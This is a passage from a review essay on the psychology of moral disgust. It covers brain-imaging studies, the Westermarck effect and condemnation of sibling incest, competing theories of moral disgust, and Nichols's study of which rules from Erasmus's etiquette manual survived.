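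Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Different Timing Features in Brain Processing of Core and Moral Disgust Pictures*, showed 18 students pictures of physically disgusting things such as vomit, immoral acts such as picking a pocket, and neutral objects. Other people had rated the disgusting and immoral pictures as equally intense. The brain's response to the disgusting pictures became distinctive about a tenth of a second after they appeared, while its response to the immoral pictures did so only after about a fifth of a second.

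Yang and colleagues found the opposite order with sentences. Their 16 participants read descriptions such as "a person at a party is stealing money". In one session, they had to press a key only if the act was physically disgusting, using one hand if it was wrong and the other if it was acceptable. When the act wasn't disgusting, their brains still briefly prepared one hand to move, so they had apparently worked out whether it was wrong before they knew whether it was disgusting. No such preparation appeared when disgust determined which hand to use and wrongness determined whether to press. The effect is fragile, though, because they required a significant signal in five consecutive time windows and one narrowly missed significance.

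Both teams concluded that physical disgust and morality involve different processing. The conflicting order suggests that much of the difference comes from the materials, since vomit is recognisable at a glance but pickpocketing takes longer to understand. In any case, Rozin, Haidt and Fincher would expect two routes to the same output to take different amounts of time. Yang's results do count against the stronger claim that people must feel physical disgust before they can judge something wrong. They don't show whether a theft, once someone has judged it wrong, produces any part of the disgust response.

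### A brain pattern trained on disgusting pictures

Earlier imaging studies often relied on activity in the insula as a sign of disgust, but this region also responds to anger, anxiety and uncertainty. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A neurofunctional signature of subjective disgust generalizes to oral distaste*, looked for a more specific pattern across the whole brain. They scanned 78 people while they rated how much pictures disgusted them, and trained a statistical model to predict the ratings from the scans. The model also predicted ratings in 30 new people, and no single region predicted disgust as well as the whole pattern.

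*Rotten to the core* reports that the same pattern, applied to other experiments without retraining, generalised to 30 people tasting something unpleasant and to 43 people receiving unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game. This is better evidence than activity in a single muscle or region, because a pattern learned only from pictures could not have been fitted to tastes or money. But the pattern partly overlaps with similar ones for fear and for negative feelings in general. A worse offer is also more unpleasant, so some of the match may reflect unpleasantness alone.

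Anger is the obvious alternative to disgust as a response to unfairness, but their comparison patterns did not include one for anger. *Does unfairness evoke anger or disgust?* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by combining imaging studies with a total of 3,266 participants. Unfairness shared activity in the insula with both emotions. It also shared activity in two regions of the frontal cortex with disgust only, which slightly favours disgust. However, overlap between averaged maps is a much cruder test than a trained pattern.

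Gan's disgust pattern correlates only weakly with judgments of wrongdoing in general. In *A sensitive and specific neural signature robustly predicts graded computations*, Hopp, Youk and colleagues scanned 151 people in the United States and the Netherlands as they judged how wrong various acts were. Across four groups of participants, the disgust pattern's correlations with these judgments were 0.05 to 0.15, compared with 0.16 to 0.46 for a pattern for general negative feeling. Hopp and colleagues also trained a pattern on the judgments of wrongness, and it had almost no correlation with disgust at pictures (0.03).

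This doesn't contradict the result for unfair offers, because an act can be very wrong without being disgusting. The worst acts were also an exception. In comparisons of brain activity for acts rated 3 and 4 out of 4 for wrongness, the disgust pattern identified the worse acts 73% to 87% of the time, but lower on the scale it did no better than chance. Chapman's team likewise found more muscle activity at offers of $1 but no reliable increase between $5 and $3. Perhaps only serious wrongs trigger disgust, but the acts in Hopp's study included violations of sanctity, and some of the worst may have been physically disgusting too.

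## Condemning other people's incest: is moral disgust an adaptation or a byproduct?

A low offer in a money game breaks a norm, but it also costs the player money, so moral disgust is hard to separate from disappointment. Moral disgust is easier to isolate in reactions to sibling incest. Most people find the idea of sex with their own brother or sister disgusting, and most societies forbid it. Researchers can measure both a person's disgust at incest with their own sibling and their condemnation of it in strangers, and can ask about the childhood experiences that seem to produce the disgust.

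If the experiences that strengthen people's aversion to committing incest also strengthen their condemnation of it in others, the aversion probably contributes to the moral judgment. This would not show whether natural selection favoured the condemnation itself or whether it is a byproduct of the aversion.

### The Westermarck effect

Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful recessive gene, so they tend to be less healthy. Selection should therefore favour people who avoid sex with close kin. But people can't see genetic relatedness, so an evolved mechanism has to rely on signs of it. In 1891 Edward Westermarck proposed that children who grow up together develop a sexual aversion to each other, which researchers now call the Westermarck effect. He also argued that the incest taboo grew out of this aversion, because people condemn in others what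 they would hate to do themselves.

The early evidence came from unrelated children who were raised together. Some families in China and Taiwan adopted a baby girl, raised her with their son and later married the two. Arthur Wolf found that these marriages produced fewer children and more divorces than others. On Israeli kibbutzim, where children grew up in communal groups, members of the same group almost never married. Fessler and Navarrete point out in *Third-party attitudes toward sibling incest* that both findings have other explanations. Foster families often mistreated the adopted brides, and kibbutz children met many other possible partners during military service. Rantala (2011) reviewed the research and judged the human evidence fairly weak.

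### Years under one roof

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003), in *Does morality have a biological basis?*, looked for the effect in ordinary families. They asked 186 Californian students to rank 19 acts by how wrong they were. The acts ranged from smoking marijuana to molesting a child and included consensual sex and marriage between a brother and sister. Asking only about other people's acts made honest answers easier to get, since few people will admit to any attraction to a sibling. The students also reported how long they had lived with each of their siblings.

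Among the 112 students with a sibling of the opposite sex, those who had lived with that sibling for longer condemned incest more (a correlation of 0.29 overall, 0.40 for men and 0.23 for women). Years lived with a sibling of the same sex had almost no correlation with condemnation (0.01). A stable or traditional family is therefore unlikely to be the cause, because it would keep brothers together as much as brothers and sisters.

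Living together also mattered more than kinship. Once the researchers controlled for years of co-residence, genetic relatedness no longer predicted condemnation. Among 13 students whose opposite-sex siblings were all adopted or step-siblings, the correlation between co-residence and condemnation was 0.61. The sample is very small, but the correlation appeared even though all 13 knew that these siblings were not blood relatives.

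The overall effect is modest, since a correlation of 0.29 means that co-residence accounts for about 8% of the variation in how strongly students condemned incest. Students who had never lived with their opposite-sex siblings still put incest near the middle of the list, well above speeding and drunkenness. Fessler and Navarrete reasonably take this as a sign that people also learn the taboo from their culture.

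### A mother and a newborn

Seeing their mother care for a new baby gives older children a better sign of kinship than years of co-residence. Younger children can't have seen this, so they have to rely on how long they have lived together. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, therefore predicted that the length of co-residence would matter only for people who hadn't seen their mother care for the sibling as a baby. They surveyed more than 600 people about favours they had done for their siblings, willingness to donate a kidney, disgust at imagining sexual contact with a sibling, and condemnation of sibling incest.

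| | Correlation with years together, if the person had not seen their mother with the newborn sibling | The same correlation, if they had |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism towards the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Disgust at sexual contact with the sibling (ranked) | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Condemnation of strangers' sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |

People who had seen their mother with the baby were at least as generous and as averse to incest as the others, however long they had lived with the sibling. The others reached the same level only after roughly 14 to 18 years of living together. Lieberman and colleagues infer that the brain keeps an estimate of how closely related each familiar person is and uses it to regulate both generosity and sexual aversion. Finding the same pattern in both measures is good evidence for a shared estimate, because nothing obvious in a child's moral education would link incest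 to kidney donation in this way.

The evidence on condemnation is the weakest part. It comes from only 74 people, and the difference between the two correlations for condemnation was not clearly significant. The students who ranked the 19 acts match those in the 2003 study in number, sex and age, so they appear to be the same people. If so, this is a finer analysis of the old result rather than a second result. Among those who had not seen their mother with the baby, years with a sibling predicted condemnation of sex and marriage between mother and son about as well as they predicted condemnation of sibling incest. Lieberman and colleagues call this a coincidence, because children who live longer with their siblings usually live longer with their mothers too. They may be right, but the effect is then less specific than the theory suggests.

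### Why care what strangers do?

An independent study by Fessler and Navarrete supports the main finding. They gave 233 students a story about an adult brother and sister who share a home to save money, begin a consensual affair and pose as husband and wife. The students rated their disgust and how comfortable they would be living near or working with the couple. They then read that the police had arrested the pair, and chose a fine and a prison sentence.

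Both women and men reacted more strongly to other people's incest if they had a sibling of the opposite sex, whether or not that was a step-sibling. General attitudes to sex, crime and punishment predicted the reaction better than having an opposite-sex sibling. Fessler and Navarrete concede that parents with both sons and daughters may simply teach the taboo more. But it is hard to see why such teaching would depend on how many years siblings lived together only for children who had never seen their mother with their baby sibling.

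It is still puzzling that people object to private incest between two people they don't know. People may have evolved to stop their relatives from inbreeding, which would make the condemnation an adaptation. Someone whose brother and sister have an unhealthy child together loses the chance of a healthy niece or nephew, and in a small band, many of the couples a person could influence were relatives. Fessler and Navarrete doubt this explanation, because a mechanism that can tell siblings from strangers should not react so strongly to incest between fictional characters.

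Fessler and Navarrete think condemnation of other people's incest is a byproduct of what they call egocentric empathy, in which people imagine themselves in someone else's position but keep their own feelings. An adult who watches a baby happily eat faeces feels sick, although the baby is enjoying it. In the same way, readers of the incest story may imagine sex with their own sibling. This habit could be harmful, since it draws people into others' business. Fessler and Navarrete suggest that it survived because reacting to other people's contamination was useful, as someone who handles filth can infect everyone nearby. When disgust later spread to sex, the habit spread too.

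The byproduct explanation seems better, mainly because it needs no separate mechanism for policing incest. But nobody has shown that the students were thinking of their own siblings. If they were, having a brother should make a woman react more strongly to a story about a brother and sister, but not to one about two brothers. If condemnation evolved to protect relatives, people should instead object most when the couple belong to their own family.

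### Does the taboo rest on the instinct?

Even if the aversion makes individuals condemn incest more, it may not be the reason societies have a rule against incest. Cofnas (2020) argues in *Are moral norms rooted in instincts?* that it isn't, and develops two older objections to Westermarck.

The philosopher Bernard Williams noticed that people feel averse to sex with those they grew up with, whereas the taboo is about siblings. A rule that expressed the aversion would forbid sex between childhood housemates and would not cover siblings who grew up apart. Wolf objects that the aversion concerns only one's own behaviour, while the taboo applies to everyone. Strong personal inclinations don't generally turn into universal rules. Most people want to favour their relatives, for example, yet many societies have rules against nepotism.

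The philosopher Neven Sesardic answered Williams by suggesting that people explain their own aversion with the most natural category, "brother" or "sister", rather than "someone I lived with as a child". Cofnas replies that these categories seem natural largely because societies already have rules about siblings. This reply is not very convincing, because Cofnas accepts that early humans would easily have recognised mothers and their offspring, and it is a short step from there to recognising children of the same mother.

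Wolf's objection is more serious, and Cofnas supports it with a 2012 study by Lieberman and Lobel of people who grew up in kibbutz groups. In the first survey, the number of years people had spent with their group had no significant effect on how wrong they thought sex between its members was. In the second, people ranked ten acts from most to least wrong. Those who had spent longer with their groups ranked such sex as slightly worse (a correlation of 0.34), and their own sexual aversion accounted for the link. But sex between classmates had an average rank of 8.86, so people considered it more acceptable than speeding (6.66) and much more acceptable than sex between siblings (3.76). Aversion may have slightly affected people's judgments, but it did not lead them to see a permitted act as seriously wrong.

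The kibbutz is a doubtful test for either side, though. Shor and Simchai (2009) reexamined this case and challenged both of Westermarck's claims. According to Cofnas, a third of the former kibbutz children they interviewed recalled a strong attraction to someone in their group, another fifth recalled a moderate one, and almost nobody reported aversion. If they are right, the kibbutz is no longer good evidence for the Westermarck effect, but it also can't show that aversion fails to produce a taboo, because there was little aversion.

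Cofnas prefers the explanation that people banned incest because they noticed that incestuous couples had unhealthy children. This explains why there is a rule about siblings in particular, and why everyone cares about it, since a small group has to support members who can't work. But it doesn't easily explain Roman Egypt, where ordinary people preferred to marry their siblings for at least two and a half centuries and could presumably see the results. The view that instinct alone produces the taboo has just as much trouble explaining this history.

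Cofnas makes a good case that societies did not simply write the Westermarck effect into law. The effect may still plausibly influence how strongly each person supports a rule that exists for other reasons, and the sibling studies measured only that influence.

### Five explanations of moral disgust

Incest would disgust many people even if no rule forbade it. A general explanation of moral disgust must also cover cheating, which is not physically disgusting, and harmless violations. Standard examples of harmless violations are cleaning a toilet with the national flag and eating the family dog after it has died.

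**The co-opt thesis.** Kelly starts from gene-culture coevolution, the idea that genes affect what people can learn from each other, while culture affects which genes are useful. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd used this idea to develop the tribal instincts hypothesis, which holds that humans evolved social instincts for living in groups with shared norms. These instincts lead people to learn and follow their group's norms, show which group they belong to, and watch whether others comply. Kelly's co-opt thesis is that disgust came to supply the motivation for some of these instincts. It suited this role because people can learn to be disgusted by new things and can recognise disgust in others. When disgust supports a norm, people avoid breaking it because doing so seems disgusting as well as wrong. Offenders can also seem tainted, as can outsiders and their symbols.

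In their coordination account, Tybur and colleagues separate two questions that other writers tend to treat as one. The first is why people think disgusting acts are wrong. They answer that a moral rule burdens only those who want to break it. Someone who finds an act disgusting loses nothing if the group bans it, so disgust is an easy guide to which rules to support.

Tybur and colleagues address the second question, why people call wrongs disgusting, by drawing on *Mysteries of morality*, in which DeScioli and Kurzban analysed moral condemnation as an adaptation. When two people quarrel, bystanders who split evenly between them prolong the fight and make enemies of each other. If the bystanders all side against the same person, the fight ends sooner and harms them less. They therefore need a quick way to show whom they condemn. A disgusted face is easy to recognise, and people already associate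 it with opposition to an act.

In the low-value account of Lieberman, Billingsley and Patrick, disgust results from a low estimate of the value of eating something, touching it or having sex with someone. They don't count moral disgust as a kind of disgust. In their view, the psychology behind moral judgment uses these estimates as information, so a low estimate of sexual value can lead someone to condemn incest, but selection never gave disgust a moral function.

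In the **accretion account**, Rozin and colleagues describe moral disgust as an "opportunistic accretion of new domains of elicitors" to an old rejection system (quoted in Inbar and Pizarro's *Pollution and Purity in Moral and Political Judgment*). This is the least precise of the five accounts, because it doesn't specify how new triggers join the system or which ones should.

Clark and Fessler (2015) argue in *The Role of Disgust in Norms, and of Norms in Disgust Research* that displaying disgust signals to others that a person recognises a violation and disapproves of it. This works for any norm. Disgust once helped to support American laws against interracial marriage, and now people feel it towards those laws. A related idea is that disgust suggests a moral objection, whereas anger can look like a private grievance. The signal mainly benefits the sender by protecting their reputation,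 and it would do so even if there were no quarrel to settle.

Not all of these writers say what they expect for each kind of wrong, so some entries in this table are inferences from their accounts.

| | Incest | Cheating | Harmless violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-opt thesis | Disgust depends heavily on local norms, and offenders seem tainted | Full disgust, if the culture has attached it to this norm | Strong disgust at breaches of purity norms |
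| Coordination account | People with more sexual disgust condemn it more | A disgusted face and language, mostly in company, without a fear of touching the cheat | People condemn disgusting acts that they have no wish to do |
| Low-value account | People with more sexual disgust condemn it more | No real disgust | Disgust only if the act involves unappealing food, contact or sex |
| Accretion account | Disgust | Possibly full disgust, including a sense of contamination | Disgust, especially if the act resembles an older trigger |
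| Signalling account | Open disgust where others disapprove | The same | The same |

### Which predictions hold up?

The sibling studies fit the coordination and low-value accounts best, because both predict that a person's own sexual aversion affects their moral judgment. Kelly and Rozin could accept the result, but their accounts don't predict that older and younger siblings use different cues. The studies don't show which of the two better-fitting accounts is right. Egocentric empathy is also a rival explanation to both, since it makes the same prediction without any calculation about which rules to support.

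Tybur and colleagues have some separate evidence for that calculation. People who want a lasting, faithful partner tend to support rules against casual sex, which would help keep their partner faithful. This suggests that self-interest influences moral rules, but it doesn't show that people use disgust to work out what is in their interest.

Disgust alone doesn't seem to make people judge an innocent act wrong. In an experiment that Cofnas discusses, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at a particular word, then used the word in a story about a student who chose topics for discussion. On a 100-point scale of wrongness, the average rating rose from 2.7 to 14, which still counts as not wrong. Most people also think that picking one's nose in private is disgusting but permissible. Tybur and colleagues allow for such cases by saying that an act must first be a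 candidate for moral judgment. But they say little about what makes an act a candidate, which makes their account hard to refute.

The accounts differ more clearly on cheating. Tybur and colleagues expect people to express disgust at wrongdoers without feeling an urge to avoid contact with them. They note that people who say they are morally disgusted are usually angry as well, often want to lash out at the offender, and seldom call the offence "gross". But people do seem to avoid contact with at least some wrongdoers. In Rozin's ratings, a murderer's laundered sweater was almost as unwelcome as one from a tuberculosis patient. This fits Kelly and Rozin better, although the raters may have worried about what others would think of them for wearing it. Murder is also an extreme case, and people might not mind wearing a tax cheat's sweater.

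The money game results are hard to explain if moral disgust is mainly a signal. Chapman's players reacted just as much to a computer's low offers, and some of their facial movements may have been too slight for anyone to see, which would make them useless for rallying or impressing bystanders. But the movements could come from a habit people learned around others, much as people gesture on the telephone. Comparing people's faces when they are alone and when others are watching would help to settle this. The results are also hard to explain on the low-value account, because an offer of $1 involves no food, touch or sex.

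Inbar and Pizarro conclude that most wrongs that reliably disgust people involve food or sex, and that unfairness is a poorly explained exception. Six-year-olds agree that being very mean is "disgusting", but this evidence is uncertain because the researchers gave them no other negative word to choose.

Studies of harmless violations have so far done little to distinguish between the accounts. Kelly cites research by Haidt and colleagues in which many people condemned such acts. But most of the examples involve food, sex or dirt, which all five accounts can explain. The flag story is the most promising case for Kelly because the offence lies in what the flag symbolises, but that story also involves a toilet. Asking about someone who burns the flag in private would be more informative. If this disgusted patriots and made them unwilling to touch the person's belongings, their reaction would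 be hard to explain on the low-value account.

### How does a broken rule first disgust anyone?

Cochrane's main objection to the co-opt thesis, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that Kelly never explains how a norm violation first comes to trigger disgust. Once one person gapes in disgust at an offence, others can pick up the reaction, but this doesn't explain why the first person gaped. Kelly suggests that disgust at a food may transfer to the people who eat it, but this can't account for most norms. Kelly also suggests that disgust responds to abnormality in general. Cochrane replies that an eclipse is abnormal but disgusts nobody, and asks why a broken norm should produce disgust rather than shock, anger or embarrassment.

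Inbar and Pizarro similarly find it unclear why disgust in particular would have come to support norms. People also recoil from predators, loud noises and extreme heat, and these reactions are older than disgust and at least as easy to attach to new things.

Incest can disgust people before anyone makes a rule about it, so there is no need to explain how disgust became attached to the rule. The same is true of rules about excrement and rotten food, and cultural selection may then help such rules last. Cochrane's complaint concerns offences like cheating and hypocrisy, which involve nothing physically disgusting.

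The coordination account largely avoids the problem. On that view, people only have to make a disgusted face at a cheat, whether or not they feel disgust, and others will understand it because they have seen it directed at acts like incest. Inbar and Pizarro ask why anger wouldn't do just as well. Tybur and colleagues can answer that people also get angry over private quarrels, so an angry face is less clearly an invitation to condemn.

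Inbar and Pizarro describe another route, in which disgust attaches to something people already frown on, such as smoking, and turns it into a moral offence. They predict that, over time, disgusting habits will become moral issues only where a convention against them already existed. They also speculate that people treat cheats as outsiders, a group people may once have avoided for fear of disease. This would provide a first trigger for Kelly's account, but there is no direct evidence for it yet.

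Kelly could also argue that people learn moral disgust within their own lifetimes, if the brain can come to predict disgust from an idea alone. The learning might have begun with offences that were both dishonest and physically revolting. Someone sold rotten meat by a trader who swore it was fresh had good reason to feel both sick and cheated, and might later have felt a little sick at the thought of the trader. If moral disgust began this way, people should have felt it toward crooked butchers and adulterers long before they felt it toward people who falsify their accounts. Old insults and court records might show whether they did.

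## Table manners: why norms against disgusting acts survive

Saliva already disgusts most people, so they don't have to learn to find spitting in a glass disgusting. In *On the genealogy of norms*, the philosopher Shaun Nichols (2002) argues that this helps rules against such acts survive, because a norm is more likely to last if it forbids something that people already find upsetting. In later work, he calls this fit between norm and emotion "affective resonance".

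Nichols follows the anthropologist Dan Sperber in asking which ideas last once they exist, given what human minds are like. He deliberately leaves aside how norms begin, because there are many plausible stories and almost no records to help choose between them. For example, the weak may have invented the first rule against hurting people to restrain the strong, or neighbours may have agreed to it because they all gained.

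### How an emotion could preserve a rule

One reason norms against disgusting acts survive is that they are memorable. In a 1963 experiment, people recalled emotional words such as "vomit" worse than neutral words after two minutes, but better after a week. Tradition depends on long-term memory, so rules about upsetting acts should survive better than dull ones.

People also take rules against disgusting acts more seriously than other table manners. In experiments reported in *Norms with feeling* (Nichols 2002), participants compared a dinner guest who drinks tomato soup from the bowl with one who spits into a glass of water before drinking it. They thought the spitting was much worse and were more likely to say it would be wrong even if the host allowed it. Participants who were less easily disgusted judged the spitting less harshly and were more willing to accept it if the host did. This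 suggests that disgust contributes to the judgment and doesn't just accompany it.

In the cultural selection of norms, unlike in genetic co-option, disgust can stay the same while the norms change. A society tries out many rules, forgets most of them, and keeps a larger share of those that forbid disgusting things than of other rules. After a few centuries, disgust supports much of the society's etiquette, although nobody is disgusted by anything new.

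Disgust can help a rule against cheating survive only if people already find cheating disgusting, so affective resonance can't explain how they came to find it disgusting. Anger or sympathy for the victim could also help the rule survive, but that wouldn't explain moral disgust either.

### Elias on spitting

The sociologist Norbert Elias had already connected disgust with manners in *The Civilizing Process* (1939), a history based largely on European etiquette manuals. Medieval verses told diners not to spit across the table "in the manner of hunters", and to spit beside the washbasin, not into it. In 1530 the scholar Erasmus told boys to turn away when spitting and to tread anything purulent into the ground. In 1672 the writer Courtin wrote that it was no longer decent to spit on the floor in front of people of rank, even if one then put a foot on it. A manual of 1729 recommended using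 a handkerchief, and a nineteenth-century English manual told readers never to spit.

Elias believed that as modern states formed, social pressure made people more easily disgusted. Disgust then gave force to manners and, as Kelly notes, helped mark class divisions. Nichols observes more simply that, in the same passages, Elias describes many new prohibitions on disgusting acts but no repeals.

On its own, Elias's history of manners is weak evidence for affective resonance, because he followed rules that survived and paid little attention to those that disappeared. The history of spitting would look the same even if rules about cutlery and hats had lasted just as well.

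### Sixty-one rules from Erasmus

Nichols therefore needed a list of old rules that included ones that had died out, and chose Erasmus's *On Good Manners for Boys* (1530). It was probably the most important manners book ever written. It went through 130 editions, and many later manuals copied large parts of it. Nichols took every rule from the passages on the nose, the mouth, the private parts and dress, and from the first paragraph on table manners. Five items seemed partly current and partly out of date, so Nichols reworded three and split the other two, which brought the list to 61 items.

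Three coders worked independently, without knowing the source of the items or the purpose of the study. One decided which items involved something likely to cause core disgust, with particular attention to bodily fluids. The other two judged whether each item fitted present-day manners, and agreed on 88% of the items.

Seventeen items involved something disgusting. Erasmus permitted the act in four of them, such as catching spittle in a cloth when treading it into the ground would be wrong. Both coders said that manners today forbid all four. Nichols excluded these four, leaving 57 items.

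| | Still part of manners | No longer part of manners |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids something disgusting | 12 | 1 |
| Does not involve anything disgusting | 12 | 32 |

92% of the rules against disgusting acts survived, compared with 27% of the others. If the rules were independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 times. But they aren't fully independent, because many of the rules against disgusting acts concern the same few bodily fluids, such as spit, vomit and urine. A society that remained strict about these fluids would probably keep most of those rules.

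A small advantage in each generation can produce a gap of this size. Suppose a society has a 99% chance of keeping one rule from each generation to the next and a 94% chance of keeping another, and that neither rule returns once lost. Their chances of surviving *n* generations are 0.99ⁿ and 0.94ⁿ. After one generation, the difference is five percentage points. After twenty generations, roughly the time between Erasmus and today, the first rule has an 82% chance of having survived and the second has a 29% chance.

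The same calculation in reverse converts Nichols's counts into rates per generation. A survival rate of 92% over twenty generations means keeping 99.6% of the rules in each generation, and 27% means keeping about 94%. These are only averages, since real rules probably disappear in bursts, when fashions change or a government falls. Still, disgust could have made this difference without anyone at the time noticing.

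### Other explanations for the count

The comparison may exaggerate how much disgust helps a norm survive. Many of the rules that don't involve disgust come from passages on clothing and dining, and a rule about a garment usually disappears when people stop wearing it, whereas a rule about blowing one's nose can still apply. A fairer comparison would use rules about the body that differ only in how disgusting the forbidden act is.

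Nichols gives a few examples from John Russell's *Boke of Nurture* (1460), which tells readers not to twist their necks, be slow to hear, laugh loudly, pick their ears, retch or spit too far. People today rarely object to the first three but do object to the others. This supports the affective resonance hypothesis, although Nichols already knew the hypothesis when choosing the examples.

Etiquette manuals are also an imperfect record of what people did. Nichols concedes that their authors may have been trying to introduce new norms, or writing for an unusual audience. Victorian manuals have a similar problem. *The Habits of Good Society*, a thesis on these manuals, connects them with the ambitions and anxieties of people who hoped to rise in society. Some of Erasmus's rules look arbitrary, and if few people ever followed them, their absence today doesn't mean that a norm died out. Counting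 them as lost norms would make rules unrelated to disgust seem less durable than they were.

Erasmus's book also succeeded where other manuals failed, so it isn't a random sample, and its success may have helped to preserve its rules. But that should have helped the rules about cutlery too, so it can't easily explain the gap between the two groups of rules. Coding several manuals from each century, including obscure ones, would show whether the pattern holds more widely and when each rule disappeared.

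Elias's own theory is a more serious rival. It suggests that people may find an act disgusting because their society has forbidden it for centuries. Nichols's coder, who judged which acts were disgusting, was a modern person who had grown up with the rules that survived, so the rules' survival could explain the disgust. Nichols responds by restricting the claim to body products, which disgust people in many cultures and periods. This is a good answer for vomit but a weaker one for a used handkerchief.

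The history of spitting contains evidence that disgust preceded the rules and also that the rules increased disgust. Erasmus wanted boys to tread on what they spat in case it nauseated someone, so some disgust at spittle clearly came before the stricter rules. But in 1729 spitting into a handkerchief was polite, and Nichols lists it among the acts that are now unacceptable and likely to cause disgust. Most plausibly, an existing dislike of saliva helped the early rules last, and growing up with those rules then made people more sensitive. Affective resonance requires only that the existing dislike helped the rules last.

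But it doesn't explain why the rules became stricter. Strimling, Eriksson and de Barra (2018), in *Asymmetries in punishment propensity may drive the civilizing process*, propose that people who prefer strict norms about hygiene and violence punish more readily than people who prefer lax ones. The Institute for Futures Studies' summary, *The road to civilization goes through threat and punishment*, gives the example of someone who sneezes into a hand. A person with strict views feels threatened and frowns, whereas hardly anyone frowns at a person for using a tissue. Over many such encounters, the strict norm becomes more common.

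This theory also predicts that rules against disgusting acts will last, but it attributes this to enforcement and doesn't require better memory. The two explanations are compatible, and Nichols's count can't distinguish between them. Examining disgusting acts that people usually commit alone would help. Memory should preserve rules about these acts as well as any others, but disapproval can't preserve them if no one sees the act.

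### Rats, maggots and hospital toilets

Experiments on storytelling test more directly whether disgust helps ideas to spread. In *Emotional Selection in Memes*, Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) took 12 urban legends, which people tell as true, and wrote mildly, moderately and highly disgusting versions of each. In one legend, a man buys a drink with a dead rat in it. Depending on the version, he smells the rat before drinking, drinks some of the liquid, or also swallows pieces of the rat.

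Forty-two students each read all 12 legends at one level of disgust. For 10 of the legends, students were more willing to pass on the most disgusting version than the mildest, even though they found the most disgusting versions less plausible overall. They were no more willing to pass on the medium versions than the mild ones.

Heath and colleagues also studied legends that had spread outside the laboratory. They coded 76 legends for seven disgusting themes, such as contact with bodily substances, and counted how many of ten websites listed each one. Each additional theme raised a legend's chance of appearing on another site by about 20%. This evidence is useful because it doesn't rely on what people say they would do, but the people who run such websites may enjoy gruesome stories more than most.

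Disgust could help a story spread by making people more likely to choose to read it, remember it, or pass it on. Eriksson and Coultas (2014) tested all three in *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats* and found an advantage for disgusting legends each time. But the versions they compared sometimes differed in more than disgust. In one pair, which appears in Cultural Evolution Society teaching slides, a woman who has been baking either finds maggots in the flour or tastes the cake mix and finds it better than ever. The maggot version is also bad news, while the other is good news, and people often remember bad news better whether or not it is disgusting.

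Later results are much less consistent. Eriksson, Coultas and de Barra (2016), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Emotional Selection on Transmission of Information*, found that Indian participants were less interested than Americans in stories about things like rats, and more interested in happy surprises. In *Chicken tumours and a fishy revenge*, 120 people retold legends in chains of three, each working from the previous person's version. Highly emotional legends survived more accurately, but whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant made no difference. Stubbersfield (2022), in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, reviewed this research and concluded that the evidence for a preference for sharing disgusting content is strongest among Americans. The audience probably matters too, since people may hold back unpleasant stories to make a good impression.

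*From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022), a large preregistered study, found no advantage for disgust. It used two versions of a short report about a disease outbreak in a hospital. In one, the likely source was contaminated faeces in the toilets, and in the other, the disease spread by touch. Sixty chains of three people retold each version, and the two survived about equally well. When 1,200 other people said whether they would share the report, disgust made no difference to sharing with friends, and people sharing anonymously were slightly more willing to share the version without faeces.

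This is a fairly severe test, because only one detail changed and Acerbi scored how much of the whole story survived. Both versions also concerned infection, which may have held people's attention either way. A single story can't show that disgust never helps, but if the advantage were as large and general as the early experiments suggested, some sign of it should have appeared. An advantage of only about six percentage points per generation would be enough to produce the Erasmus result, and an experiment of this size could easily miss it.

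All these experiments are also only indirect evidence for Nichols's claim, because a friend may enjoy hearing an entertaining story about a rat but resent hearing a rule about spitting. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025) comes closer to testing the claim by following how rules arise. Participants read about an island with blue and yellow creatures and learned a fact, such as that purple berries are poisonous to the yellow ones. Each text then passed through a chain of four generations of participants. Across 368 completed chains covering five such facts, new norms emerged from information about safety.

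The dangers included poison, freezing water and snakes, but the study was not designed to compare disgusting dangers with others. An obvious next step would be to test whether berries covered in dung produce a lasting prohibition more often than equally dangerous poisonous ones. If they did, that would be much better evidence for affective resonance than another experiment on urban legends.

### Rules without disgust, and the moral-conventional dispute

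Plenty of rules survive without disgust. Erasmus said that the cup and knife belong on the right, and they still do. Nichols claims only that disgust makes a rule more likely to survive, so such cases don't refute him, but they do raise the question of how much emotion contributes. Kelly and Morar, in *I Eat, Therefore I Am*, describe a general psychology of norms in which anyone who absorbs a rule becomes motivated to follow it and to punish people who break it, whatever the rule says. On this view, even a misplaced knife can provoke some irritation. Disgust would then matter mostly when a rule is new, or when a child is first learning it, because people feel disgust before the rule itself motivates them.

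Nichols also built a theory of moral judgment on the same idea, and this theory has run into more problems. Developmental psychologists such as Turiel had distinguished moral norms, like the one against pulling hair, from conventional norms, like the one against wearing pyjamas to school. People supposedly think moral violations are more serious, are wrong everywhere regardless of what any authority says, and are wrong because they harm someone or violate someone's rights, whereas they think an authority could permit conventional violations. Nichols proposed that people respond to a violation in the moral way if it also upsets them, and in the conventional way if it doesn't. That would explain why spitting in a glass, though harmless, seems wrong even with the host's permission.

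Kelly, Stephen Stich and others argue that the distinction is unsound because the features on each list don't reliably occur together. In their 2007 study, some participants thought that whipping sailors who had been drunk on duty, or using extreme methods to train soldiers, was acceptable in some scenarios but not in others. If the distinction were sound, participants would have condemned these acts in every scenario, because the acts cause obvious harm. Kelly also points out that many people give the moral response to disgusting acts that harm nobody, and that Nichols's participants disagreed about the spitting guest.

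The last two points are a problem for Turiel more than for Nichols, who expects disgust to make harmless acts seem wrong and expects easily disgusted people to object most. The whipping of sailors is harder for Nichols to explain, because some people approved of it in certain circumstances even though it is upsetting to think about.

Affective resonance doesn't depend on the moral-conventional distinction. It requires people to remember disgusting violations better or to take them more seriously, and the results on spitting support this whether or not moral norms are a separate category. Without the distinction, though, it is harder to extend the account from manners to morality. Nichols suggests that rules against harm have lasted for the same reason as rules against spitting, since even babies become upset when others are in distress. But Nichols also cites the philosopher Richard Brandt's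 report that the Hopi let children tie up birds and leave them to starve, while believing that the birds felt pain. Similarly, medieval diners spat on the floor even though they presumably disliked the sight of other people's phlegm. An emotion may help to preserve an existing rule, but it doesn't guarantee that a society will adopt one.

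## Washing away guilt: the metaphor account and its failed replications

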